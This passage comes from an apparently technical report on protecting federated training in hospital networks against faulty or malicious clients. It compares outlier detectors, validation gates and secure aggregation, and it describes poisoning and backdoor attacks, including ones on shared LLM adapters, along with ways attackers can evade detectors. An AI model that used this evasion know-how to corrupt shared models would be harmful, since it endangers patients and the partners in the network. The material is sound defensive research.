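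Leaving the suspect update out when computing the mean and standard deviation also works if there is only one bad update, and gives −8 a score of about 73. But if the hospital that sent 1.2 sends −8 instead, each bad update is included in the mean and standard deviation used to score the other, and both scores drop to 2.7. The MAD score stays at about 60.

The MAD has a different weakness. With few clients, it can be very small by chance. Suppose ten honest hospitals send 0.8, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 1.0, 1.0, 1.01, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.2. The MAD is 0.01, and the hospitals that sent 0.8 and 1.2 both score 13, although those values were unremarkable before. A sensible coordinator would also require a minimum absolute difference before flagging anyone.

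### CustodianFL step by step

CustodianFL is a two-stage detector that Han, Wu and colleagues presented in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* in February 2026. They designed it for business settings, which they say typically have fewer than ten clients.

In the first stage, the server checks the current round for signs of a problem by computing the cosine similarity of each client's model to the last global model and to the same client's model from the previous round. If any similarity falls below a threshold γ, the second stage starts. Otherwise, the server averages all the models as usual. The second stage always runs in the first round because there is no history to compare against.

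In the second stage, the server measures the distance between each client's model and the last global model. Since every client started from that global model, this distance is the length of its update. The server computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these lengths and removes every client whose length exceeds μ + λσ. To save time, both stages normally use only the second-to-last layer of the network. (CustodianFL also gives clients a cryptographic proof that the server ran the checks.)

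The server computes μ and σ from all clients in the round, including the suspect, and divides by n − 1 when computing σ. With ten clients, no score can therefore be more than 2.85σ from μ, so the second stage could never remove a client at λ = 3. The paper often refers to the "3σ rule", but Han and colleagues use a default λ of 0.5, and 2 for label flipping.

λ was set to 0.5 because it gave the best results of six values tried, from 0.5 to 3, with four malicious clients out of ten. A low value was needed because four clients in ten can all exceed the threshold only if λ is below 1.16, and only 0.5 and 1 met that condition. With λ = 0.5, the second stage caught all the malicious models and removed no honest ones in the test where attackers sent random weights.

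In the ten-hospital example, the lengths have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 2.22. The threshold is 8.35 at λ = 3, 6.1 at λ = 2 and 2.8 at λ = 0.5, so only the two lower settings flag the faulty hospital.

A low λ can remove honest clients when there is no gross outlier. If the tenth hospital had sent 1.0, the threshold at λ = 0.5 would be 1.06, and the server would remove the three honest hospitals that sent 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. For normally distributed lengths, about 31% of clients exceed such a threshold. CustodianFL therefore depends on its first stage not raising an alarm in normal rounds.

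The first stage may miss harmful updates because it compares whole models, and one round of training usually changes a model only slightly. At γ = 0.5, the setting that Han and colleagues found satisfactory, a client's model must turn more than 60 degrees from the last global model to trigger the second stage. That requires an update at least 87% as long as the global model. An update a tenth as long as the global model cannot lower the similarity below about 0.995, whatever its direction. The tests of γ used random weights and model replacement, which are both large changes. A hospital with swapped labels late in training might never trigger the second stage.

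### Comparing a client with its own past

Comparing a hospital's update with its own past updates suits a small network because the comparison does not depend on the number of partners. The faulty hospital sent values near 1.0 before its software upgrade, so −8 is a sharp change.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its last one. It corrects for how the shared model has changed since then, using an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. A client's suspicion score is its average prediction error over several rounds. If the scores fall into more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups and treats the high-scoring group as malicious.

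FLANDERS makes a forecast for all clients together. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, argue that honest training follows a regular path and is therefore easier to predict than an attack. Each round works as follows:

1. The server arranges the clients' models in a table Θₜ, with one column per client and one row per parameter.
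2. It forecasts this table from the previous one as AΘₜ₋₁B. The matrix A captures how parameters influence one another, and B does the same for clients. The server fits both to recent rounds by least squares.
3. Each client's score is the distance between its actual column and the forecast.
4. The server keeps the k clients with the lowest scores and excludes the others.
5. In its records, it replaces each excluded model with an earlier one from the same client or with the global model. Otherwise a persistent fault would soon look normal.

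The full matrix A would have a row and a column for every parameter, so FLANDERS uses a random sample of 500 parameters. It also needs a robust averaging rule in the first round, when there is no history.

Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS on four standard image collections with 100 clients, each holding a different mix of image types. When 20% of clients were bad, FLANDERS caught all of them under three of four attacks and flagged no honest clients. The fourth attack, OPT, searches for the shift that does the most damage to the average. Against OPT, FLANDERS caught only 13% of bad clients on two of the collections, fewer than random guessing would have found. When 80% of clients were bad, it caught all of them under every attack.

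These results depend on knowing the number of attackers, which a real coordinator, such as one in a hospital network, would have to guess. In every reported test, precision (the share of flagged clients that are bad) equals recall (the share of bad clients that are flagged), which implies that the server excluded exactly as many clients as there were attackers.

FLDetector did no better than chance in the same tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the attackers changed at random from round to round, while FLDetector averages over rounds, which assumes that the same clients stay bad. That assumption fits a hospital with a broken export, whose updates stay bad until somebody repairs it.

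Attackers who know how FLANDERS works can use it to make the model less accurate. When attackers knew which 500 parameters the server was monitoring, accuracy on handwritten digits was 65% with FLANDERS and 78% without it.

Training loss, a measure of the model's error, takes much less computation to check, and clients often report it anyway. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks how each client's reported loss departs from its expected trend. Swapped labels should clearly raise the loss. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 8/9, the standard loss is ln(9/8), or about 0.12. If the label is swapped, the loss is ln 9, or about 2.2. An honest hospital would report that increase without knowing its cause, but an attacker can report a false number.

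### Looking inside the update

A backdoor may need changes in only a few layers, and these may not show up in the length of the whole update. Several detectors therefore examine layers separately or summarise the update's shape.

GShield compares only the last layer of client updates. In the first 5 to 15 rounds, which are assumed to be free of attacks, the server groups clients by cosine similarity and records the mean and standard deviation of similarity for the denser group. It later excludes clients whose similarity is too far from that mean. The small-sample limit does not apply, because updates tested later are not part of the baseline. But a hospital whose labels were wrong from the first day may well have contributed to that baseline.

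*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) summarises each update in a short list of numbers, including its length, each layer's share of that length, the skewness of its values and the proportion close to zero. The server measures each list's distance from the median list and scales it by the median absolute deviation (MAD). Precision was about 0.80, so about one flagged client in five was honest. The published formula adds the features in their raw units. If a million parameters change by 0.001 on average, their absolute changes sum to 1,000, while each layer's share lies between 0 and 1, so the score mostly measures the update's overall size.

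Subramanian and colleagues' detector, FedMAST, avoids this problem by scaling each feature by its own MAD. It uses 22 features that describe an update's size, direction, shape and distribution over layers. The server computes three scores from these features. The first measures how unusual the update is within the round, and the second how unusual it is compared with previously accepted updates. The third is based on pairs of features, because an attacker who makes one feature look normal may distort the other. The server normally rejects an update if at least two of the three scores are more than three scaled MADs above the median.

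A separate check tracks the singular values of each client's updates over time. The update to a layer is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts along different directions. If one value dominates, the update is concentrated in a single direction. The server keeps a running average of small shifts in this pattern to detect steady drift. Removing this check lowered the share of bad updates caught in one attack from 99.7% to 29.6%. The check caught no bad updates in another attack, but the other scores caught them all.

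Subramanian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, drawing ten of 100 clients in each round. The table compares some of their results with those for FLANDERS. The false-alarm rates for FLANDERS follow from its precision and the number of bad clients.

| Detector and attack | Dataset | Bad clients in a round | Bad updates caught | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
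| FLANDERS, random noise | all four collections | 20 of 100 | 100% | 0% |
| FLANDERS, OPT | MNIST digits | 20 of 100 | 13% | 22% |
| FLANDERS, OPT | CIFAR-10 | 20 of 100 | 58% | 11% |
| FedMAST, scaled-up backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 96.5% | 16% |
| FedMAST, backdoor in critical layers | CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 100% | 15% |
| FedMAST, backdoor aligned with honest updates | CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 92% | 24% |

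FedMAST catches nearly every attack, including one that its authors designed to evade it, but it often rejects honest clients. With one bad client in ten and a 15% false-alarm rate, it rejects an average of 1.4 honest clients per round. Some of these false alarms may come from the threshold for the running average, which is the 85th percentile of all tracked clients or a fixed floor, whichever is higher. Whenever the percentile is above the floor, about 15% of tracked clients exceed the threshold, even if they are all honest. The false alarms also fell repeatedly on the same few clients, which would be a serious problem for an unusual hospital.

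The main tests also gave FedMAST a record of 50 earlier rounds without attacks. Starting without that record, it accepted the bad updates in the first two rounds and rejected all 98 that followed.

FLAegis uses frequency analysis as a second defence. After excluding suspects, the server uses a Fourier transform to estimate where the remaining clients' values for each parameter are most concentrated, and it uses that point instead of the mean. When 10% of clients used the subtle attack that often escaped the clustering step, this step raised final accuracy from 80.9% to 83.3%.

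### Reputation over many rounds

A single flag is weak evidence if the detector rejects 15% of honest updates. Reputation scores combine the evidence from many rounds. FedDMC, another method in the comparison by Mármol Campos and colleagues, updates a client's score as

Sᵣ = αSᵣ₋₁ + (1 − α)cᵣ,

where cᵣ can be set to 1 if the detector flags the client in round r and 0 if not. Suppose the coordinator excludes a hospital when its score exceeds 0.5, and α = 0.9. A hospital with a long clean record has a score near 0. If its export breaks and the detector flags it every time, the score passes 0.5 only in the seventh round. By then the model has absorbed six bad updates. After the repair, a hospital whose score had reached 1 would need seven clean rounds to get back in.

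With α = 0.5, two flagged rounds in a row are enough, even if both are false alarms. A malicious client can also behave well until it has built up a good score. For a hospital network, a reasonable compromise may be to exclude extreme updates at once and use the reputation score to decide when to ask about milder ones.

Designers disagree about how long a flag should count against a client. The loss-trend method gives flagged clients less weight for several rounds. FLANDERS is designed to readmit a client as soon as its updates look normal, which suits temporary faults.

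### Small adapters for large models

Hospitals that jointly adapt a large language model can send smaller updates by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix it adapts. Their product, BA, is the change to that matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and adapters of rank 8, each client sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

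Smaller updates take less computation to score, but they give attackers a new way to hide. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that clients submit the matrices A and B separately, while only their product affects the model. Their attack uses matrices that look harmless individually but have a harmful product. Suppose each matrix is a single number. Some honest hospitals send 2 and 0.5, and others send 0.5 and 2, so the product is always 1. A hospital that sends 2 and 2 submits two ordinary values, but their product is 4. The coordinator should therefore score the product. This also prevents false alarms, since two hospitals can send very different matrices that change the model in the same way.

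*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested older defences on adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model. Three of ten clients trained on harmful conversations. Under plain averaging, the share of harmful test requests that the model handled safely fell from 91% to 52%. FoolsGold and FLAME raised it to only about 53%, while DnC and Multi-Krum raised it to 60%.

Tao and colleagues attribute these failures to the structure of adapter updates. The number of clients per round may matter just as much, because the server picked only three of the ten each time. Among three clients, no score measured in standard deviations can exceed 1.15, and at least two of the three would be malicious in 18% of rounds.

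Their own method scores each update without comparing clients. They train a simple classifier in advance on examples of harmless and harmful adapter updates, and it estimates the probability that each new update is harmful. In one version, the server keeps a running count of each client's harmless and harmful training steps, shrinks old counts by 5% per round, and weights the client by its share of harmless steps. This version raised safe responses to 89%. But the classifier became less reliable as the shared model changed, so the server freezes the weights after round 20. A hospital whose software broke in round 30 would therefore keep its high weight until training ended.

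Another version has each client train a second adapter for inspection only, separate from the shared model. It reached 92% and needs no freezing, but it doubles the number of trainable parameters. It also relies on clients to train both adapters on the same data. A hospital with an accidental fault would still do this, but a determined attacker would not.

The classifier works only if clients start from the same random seed as its training examples, and it transfers poorly to other base models. For large language models, *FedLNS* (2026) screens only signatures of the normalisation layers, because variation among honest clients across millions or billions of parameters can hide a harmful change. A classifier that scores each update separately is attractive for a small consortium because it works as well with four hospitals as with forty. But the partners would first have to produce examples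 of bad clinical updates to train it, and it might miss a fault that resembles none of them.

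## What should an update pass before it is merged?

The detectors described so far can show that an update is unusual, but an unusual update may be harmless. To find out whether it does harm, somebody has to apply it to the model and test the updated model on cases with known diagnoses. A validation gate is such a test with a threshold set in advance. If the updated model misses the threshold, the coordinator does not merge the update, or does not release the model.

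Such tests need labelled cases, which are scarce, so it makes sense to start with checks that need few or none. A hospital network can check the data and code before training, the update file when it arrives, the result of a trial merge, and the model before its release to clinics.

### Before training

In the ten-hospital example, the fault begins in a data export, and counting the labels at the hospital could catch it. If 20% of the hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, swapping the labels raises the share labeled as pneumonia to 80%. A script could compare this share with the previous export's without any record leaving the hospital. This check would miss the swap at a hospital where half the X-rays show pneumonia, because the share would stay at 50%. A radiologist there could catch it by comparing ten random images with their labels, since all ten labels would be wrong.

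*Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) describes an automated check for noisy or blurred data, which faulty sensors often produce. Each client sends a compact summary of its data. The coordinator has trained a classifier on altered public data and uses it to mark the client as good or bad. The check can work even when most clients are bad. But the summary describes only the images, so a hospital with sharp X-rays and swapped labels would pass.

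*FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) filters individual images at each client. It groups images by their main features, drops the most suspicious ones and blurs the moderately suspicious ones to destroy any hidden mark. It cut the success rate of backdoors by up to 95% compared with plain averaging, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 90% in most experiments. Blurring may be a poor remedy for X-rays, though, because it could erase a faint shadow that matters for the diagnosis.

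The model and its training code need checking too. McWeeney, writing with colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University and NVIDIA, proposes a review by a governance committee before federated training starts. The committee first considers whether the model suits its intended use, based on its documentation or on tests with public or simulated data. It then certifies the model on four points:

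- whether the training pipeline performs consistently on data from all sites
- whether it is biased against any group of patients
- how likely it is to memorise individual records
- how easily an attacker could corrupt it

The depth of the review depends on the risk. A simple research model trained on de-identified data gets an expedited review, while a diagnostic model trained on identifiable records must go through every step. McWeeney suggests staging attacks in the simulator of NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source toolkit for federated learning.

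The framework sets no pass marks, and McWeeney presents it as an illustrative guide, not a validated instrument. It certifies the model and code but not the updates that follow, so it would miss a fault that arises later, such as a hospital's export breaking in round 40.

### On arrival

When an update arrives, the coordinator should first establish who sent it. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* recommends issuing each client a certificate that the coordinator can revoke. It also recommends recording each run's model version, code version, configuration and participants, and signing the software that clients install.

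The coordinator can then check the file automatically. The file should have the right number of parameters and no missing or infinite values, and the hospital should have trained from the current model, not an earlier version. The reported number of cases should also be plausible, because it sets the hospital's weight in federated averaging. If ten hospitals have 2,000 cases each and one of them reports 20,000 by mistake, its weight rises from 10% to 53%. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by weighting all clients equally.

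These checks stop outsiders and many software mismatches, but they would not stop the faulty hospital's −8, which is a valid number from a registered partner.

### One update or the merged model

Next, the coordinator can apply the updates to a copy of the model and test it. Testing each client's update separately can catch faults that a test of the merged candidate would miss. In the ten-hospital example, the merged update is 0.1, which still moves the model slightly in the right direction. A gate that only requires the merged candidate to be no worse than the current model would probably pass it. The faulty update of −8 would make the model much worse if applied alone, so a gate on each client's update would catch it.

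Testing each update on its own can be unfair to hospitals with unusual patients. After training at a children's hospital, for example, a model may do worse on other hospitals' patients and fail the test, even if averaging in its update would improve the shared model.

A compromise is to test ten merged candidates, each leaving out one hospital. The mean is 1.0 when the faulty hospital is left out and between −0.02 and 0.02 when any one of the honest hospitals is left out. Only the candidate that excludes the faulty update clearly improves the model. An unusual hospital gets a fairer test this way because each candidate combines nine hospitals' work.

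The coordinator should still test the final merged model, because the hospitals will receive that model and updates that look harmless individually can do harm when combined.

### Test cases held by the coordinator

The coordinator needs cases to test on, and the simplest source is a small labelled dataset of its own. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give each update the score

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

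where x is the current model, u the gradient that the client sent, γ the learning rate and f the model's error on the coordinator's cases. The first two terms measure how much the update lowers the error, and the third penalises long updates. The coordinator drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws the test cases after the updates arrive, so clients cannot tailor an update to them.

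Zeno can work with only one honest client, provided b is at least the number of bad clients. Xie and colleagues tested it with 20 clients on small photographs, including cases where clients had swapped labels, and it did better than the median and Krum when most clients were faulty. It used four test images per round, which may be enough to rank updates over a long training run but is far too few to judge whether a model is safe. Like DnC, Zeno drops a fixed number of updates every round, even when none are bad.

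Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted cases differently. The coordinator trains on them as if it were a client and gets its own update g₀. Each client's trust score depends on how closely its update gᵢ points in the same direction:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

An update at right angles to g₀, or pointing away from it, gets a score of zero. The coordinator rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the average weighted by trust score:

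g = Σ TSᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ.

If the coordinator's own update were 0.9 in the ten-hospital example, the nine honest hospitals would each score 1 and the faulty one 0. Rescaling would make every honest update 0.9, so the result would also be 0.9.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on images of colorectal cancer tissue, divided among 40 simulated clients, eight of them malicious. The coordinator had 100 trusted images. Without an attack, plain averaging misclassified 10% of test images. Under an attack designed against the median and trimmed mean, the error rate was 64% with plain averaging, 55% with the trimmed mean, 44% with the median and 13% with FLTrust.

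The trusted images in that test came from the same pool as the clients' images, so they were representative. When 60% of the trusted images showed just one of the eight tissue types, an attack tailored to FLTrust raised the error to 89%, about as bad as guessing. A coordinator that takes its trusted cases from a single hospital could easily get a skewed sample. All partners must therefore trust whoever selects and labels these cases.

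### Tests by the hospitals themselves

The hospitals already hold varied, labelled cases and can test the model without sharing them. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, have clients vote on the merged model:

1. The coordinator sends the merged candidate and recently accepted models to a group of clients.
2. Each client measures on its own data how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next.
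3. If the latest change is more of an outlier than recent ones, the client votes to reject.
4. If at least q clients vote to reject, the coordinator discards the merge and keeps the previous model.

Some voters may lie, and honest ones may be mistaken because they have few cases. If m of n voters lie and a share r of the honest ones judge correctly, q must satisfy

m + (1 − r)(n − m) < q ≤ r(n − m).

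The number of votes needed to reject a model, q, must be greater than the number of liars and mistaken honest voters combined, so that they cannot block a good model. It must also be no greater than the number of honest voters who judge correctly, so that they can block a bad one. If there are ten voters, three of them liars, and a share r = 0.8 of the honest voters judge correctly, only q = 5 works. With four liars, no value of q works, even though most voters are honest.

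In tests on small photographs, ten clients voted on each merge, and five votes were enough to reject it. With a history of 20 models, the clients caught every backdoor and rejected 2% to 3% of clean merges. When the coordinator tested alone on its own smaller dataset, it also caught every backdoor but rejected 11% to 19% of clean merges. Each of these results is based on at most 15 attacks. On handwritten characters, the test missed every attack with a history of ten models but caught them all with a history of 20.

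Discarding the whole merge suits a network that picks new clients each round. But if the same ten hospitals take part in every round, one persistent fault could block every merge until somebody traces it.

FLShield and CrowdGuard avoid this by judging smaller parts of the merge. A hospital that receives another's model may be able to reconstruct training data from it, so *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) blends each update with similar ones before clients test the blend. The clients report how the error changed for each class, and the server discards outlying reports. It then ranks the blends by the result for their worst class and keeps the top half. With ten hospitals, this version of FLShield would exclude five in every round, even if all ten were honest.

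In CrowdGuard, clients check every other client's model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The software compares the outputs of each model's inner layers as well as its final answers, and each client votes on which models to exclude. Checking 20 models took about 30 seconds per client.

| Method | Object of the test | Source of the cases | What the partners must trust |
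|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | each update | coordinator | coordinator, its cases and its estimate of the number of bad clients |
| FLTrust | direction of each update | coordinator | coordinator and its cases |
| BaFFLe | merged model | clients | coordinator and clearly more than half of the voters |
| FLShield | blends of similar updates | clients | coordinator and more than half of the clients |
| CrowdGuard | each client's model | clients | enclave hardware and more than half of the clients |

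Current software can run the tests, but the consortium has to write the rule that rejects an update. NVIDIA FLARE can have each site evaluate models on its local data. Flower, another open-source framework, can evaluate each round's model on the coordinator's data, the clients' data or both. FLARE's permissions and privacy filters, which McWeeney describes in detail, control access and limit data leaks but do not measure accuracy.

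### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a test set contains 200 X-rays with pneumonia and the current model finds 180 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 0.90. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 percentage points. If a candidate model finds 176, its sensitivity is 2 points lower, which is within the margin, so the gate would pass it even if it is really worse than the current model.

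Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 860 positive cases, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,460. If one X-ray in five shows pneumonia, the 1-point margin requires labelling more than 17,000 X-rays.

Testing both models on the same cases helps. If each model had its own 200 cases, the margin on the difference between them would be about 6 points. On shared cases the models mostly agree, and only the disagreements count. If the candidate misses b cases that the current model finds, and finds c that the current model misses, the standard error of the difference is

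√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 5, c = 1 and n = 200, the fall is 2 points and the margin is 2.4 points, so the result is still inconclusive even though pairing has more than halved the margin. If the models were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the candidate would occur by chance 11% of the time. With 400 positive cases and a split of 10 to 2, that probability drops to 2%. Without pairing, reaching the same certainty would require well over a thousand positive cases for each model.

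Repeated testing creates false alarms. Malkani's shortest training run lasted 101 rounds. Over that many rounds, a gate that wrongly rejects 5% of good candidates would reject about five, and testing all ten hospitals' updates separately would produce about 50 false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% per round would keep the chance of any false alarm during training to about 5%, but a split of 10 to 2 would no longer be enough to reject a candidate.

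Comparing each candidate only with the previous model can miss a gradual decline. A loss of half a point per round could pass every time and add up to 5 points after ten rounds. The gate should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed earlier model.

Even with a large test set, partners who look only at the total can miss harm to a subgroup. Suppose 20 of the 200 positive cases are children, and the current model finds 18 of them and 162 of the 180 adults. A candidate model finds 10 of the children and 170 of the adults. Both models find 180 cases, so overall sensitivity is unchanged and even the paired comparison shows no difference, but sensitivity in children has fallen from 90% to 50%.

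In *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the coordinator sets each client's trust score by comparing the client's update with a reference model and testing how differently the client's model treats two groups of people, for example in sensitivity. In a hospital network, results by site are just as important, because a model can improve on average while failing on one hospital's scanners. Small groups allow only rough tests. With 20 positive cases, the margin of error for sensitivity is about 13 percentage points. Every extra group also adds false alarms, so the partners should choose the groups in advance.

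### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

A larger test set does not help against a backdoor if no test image contains the hidden mark. In Kabir and colleagues' tests on small photographs, a backdoored model under plain averaging was 78.9% accurate, compared with 79.1% when the server removed every poisoned update. The backdoor worked on 66% of marked images under plain averaging and on less than 2% with FLShield.

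Swapping the labels of a single class is easier to detect if the gate reports results by class. On clothing images, such an attack lowered overall accuracy only from 88% to 83%, but it cut the share of the targeted class that the model recognised from 82% to 37%. FLTrust raised that share only to 60%, so it works less well against this attack than against general sabotage.

BaFFLe depends on backdoors having side effects on ordinary images. Rieger and colleagues tested it against an attacker who trains the backdoored model to stay close to the honest one, and the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. In the same test, CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model and excluded no honest ones, as it did in nearly all of their experiments, which used two standard image collections.

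A hospital network can also add marks to its test images, such as corner symbols, text labels or outlines of common devices on chest X-rays. If a small mark changes many diagnoses, something is wrong with the model. This test finds only backdoors whose marks somebody thought to try, but it takes little extra work because the partners can reuse the same labelled cases.

### Before clinical release

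During training, a gate can reasonably accept a candidate unless there is good evidence that it is worse. A model for use on patients should instead need good evidence that it is safe enough. For example, the partners could require the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be at least 0.85. A model with a sensitivity of 0.90 on 200 positive cases would pass, because the interval starts at about 0.86. With the same sensitivity on 50 positive cases, the interval would start at about 0.82 and the model would fail. A small test set would therefore delay release instead of making it easier.

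The release test needs cases that nobody has used during training. A model produced by a hundred rounds of accepting and rejecting candidates on the same 200 X-rays will tend to suit those X-rays. McWeeney proposes repeating the certification steps on the final model and then monitoring it in use.

### After a failed gate

When an update fails, the coordinator should hold it and merge the others, so that one fault does not stop training. It should tell the hospital which test the update failed and by how much, and ask what has changed at the hospital. In the ten-hospital example, this question would probably uncover the software upgrade. If the update fails narrowly, the coordinator can first repeat the test on new cases, since some failures are false alarms.

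The hospital can then rerun the round with the recorded model and code versions. If the rerun gives a different update, the fault may lie in the software or the transfer. If it gives the same update, the reviewers should look at the data. An honest hospital's update may also fail because its patients are unusual, and it may then be right to add such patients to the test set.

McWeeney suggests that consortia centralise governance under the site with the most mature processes. That site should not review its own failed updates, so the partners need to name a substitute reviewer beforehand.

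A hospital that has repaired its export should train again from the current model and pass the same checks, because its old update is out of date even if only a small part of it was wrong. If the hospital cannot find the cause, the coordinator can exclude the hospital from further rounds and revoke its certificate. Earlier updates from the same hospital may already be in the model, so the partners may have to restore an older version. The partners should agree in advance how an excluded hospital can return.

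## Can updates be checked if the coordinator cannot see them?

Almost every check on a single hospital's update requires the coordinator to read it. Some networks deliberately prevent this because an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

A coordinator that sees a client's update can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it. In the simplest case, a hospital trains a classifier with one layer of weights for one step on a single X-ray. Each weight changes in proportion to the prediction error times the brightness of one pixel. The bias, a constant that the model adds, changes in proportion to the error alone. Dividing the first change by the second gives the brightness of that pixel, so the coordinator can recover the whole X-ray from the update. Training on many images through many layers makes reconstruction harder but not always impossible. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues,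 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed sensitive records from clients' updates.

### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 5, and B and C on 4.

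| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 +5 | 15 |
| B | 5 | −7 +4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −5 −4 | −5 |

The coordinator adds 15, 2 and −5 and gets 12, the true sum, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large number, which makes each masked value look random. The hospitals also give one another shares of their masking secrets, so if one loses its connection, the others can remove its masks.

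The protection is weak in small groups. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can work out C's as 12 − 3 − 5 = 4. The sum alone can also leak information. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 showing that a malicious server may reconstruct clients' data from aggregated updates.

Homomorphic encryption has a similar effect by letting the coordinator add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. McWeeney reports that it makes training take 20% longer and messages 15 times as large. Both figures come from NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption*, a benchmark of the company's own software, and two of McWeeney's co-authors work for NVIDIA. The benchmark trained one model, which outlines the spleen on CT scans, for 100 rounds with two, four or eight clients. Training took 16% to 20% longer, and each message grew from 19 MB to 283 MB.

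The server and clients in those timed runs were on the same machine, so the times include almost none of the delay from sending larger messages. Over a 100-megabit connection, the extra 264 MB would take about 21 seconds to send. Over 100 rounds, that would add 35 minutes for uploads and another 35 for downloads to a run that took about five hours without encryption. Encrypting only three important layers cut the messages to 43 MB and the extra time to 5% or less, but it leaves the other layers readable.

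In NVIDIA's design, the hospitals hold the decryption keys, not the server. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that encrypting everyone's updates under a single key does not protect clients from one another. With a single key, a coordinator that colludes with one hospital could read all the updates.

### Checks that stop working

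In the ten-hospital example, the coordinator would see only the total, 9.0 − 8 = 1.0. Ten hospitals that each sent 0.1 would produce the same total. The coordinator cannot take a median, calculate Krum scores or compare directions, because all of these need the separate values. Wu and colleagues describe this as a general conflict, because privacy methods are designed to make updates indistinguishable, while most defences work by telling them apart.

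Leaving out one hospital at a time worked well as a test of candidates, but it would defeat the purpose of masking. If the total is 1.0 with all ten hospitals and 9.0 without the tenth, the tenth hospital's update must be −8. The coordinator could unmask every honest hospital's update in the same way.

Some checks are still possible. Hospitals can inspect their own data before training, and the coordinator can test the merged model. With homomorphic encryption, only the hospitals can test it, because the coordinator cannot decrypt it. The geometric median is also possible because it needs only weighted sums, but each hospital would have to calculate its own weight, and a dishonest hospital might not do so correctly, though a faulty one would.

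### Proofs about a hidden update

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. RoFL uses such proofs to enforce a limit on the size of masked updates:

1. Each hospital sends a commitment for every parameter, a code that fixes the number without revealing it.
2. It attaches a proof that every number lies within the allowed range, or that the whole update is no longer than the limit.
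3. The coordinator checks the proofs and discards any update that fails.
4. The coordinator adds up the remaining updates and uses the commitments to verify that the masks cancelled.

The hospitals must trust the coordinator to run the protocol correctly, though not with their data. Lycklama and colleagues found that a range proof for 8,192 parameters took 5.5 seconds to produce and 0.57 seconds to check on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. Both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so for a model with 1.3 million parameters, each hospital would need about 15 minutes per round to produce its proof, and the coordinator would need about as long to check the proofs from ten hospitals.

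To reduce the number of range proofs, RoFL lets the coordinator wait until the commitments have arrived and then request proofs for only a random sample of parameters. If 1% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of 500 misses all of them less than 1% of the time. However, a sample that size would nearly always miss an attacker who changed a single parameter.

Lycklama and colleagues suggest setting the limit at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. In the ten-hospital example, the median is 1.0, so the limit is 1.5. The faulty hospital's software would clip its update from −8 to −1.5 and attach a valid proof, and the mean would be 0.75. The proof covers only the update's length, so an update trained on swapped labels passes if it is short enough.

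The reported lengths may be more useful here than the proofs. An honest hospital with a faulty update would report a length of 8, and the coordinator could ask about it without seeing the update. Lycklama and colleagues think revealing lengths reduces privacy only marginally.

Limits on update size also work poorly against patient attackers. In tests on handwritten digits, one attacker tried to make the model read sevens as ones. With the limit in place, the attack on ordinary sevens succeeded less than 10% of the time. When the attacker targeted only European sevens, which have a bar through them, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. Few honest clients had such digits, so their updates did little to correct the error. A similar attack on photographs took 500 rounds.

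Lycklama and colleagues think this attack is unlikely in practice, but their argument assumes that clients are selected at random, and hospital networks do not select them that way. A rare disease is the medical equivalent of the barred seven, so the limit protects least where few other hospitals could correct the model.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows much richer tests. The coordinator publishes a test that takes one update and returns pass or fail, and the clients check one another's hidden updates against it. To hide its update, each hospital splits it into shares. For example, if Hospital B's update is 5, it can choose the line 5 + 2x and give three other hospitals one height each, at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. A hospital with only one height learns nothing about the 5, because lines with any starting value can pass through that height, but any two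 hospitals that combine their heights can work out the line and hence the 5.

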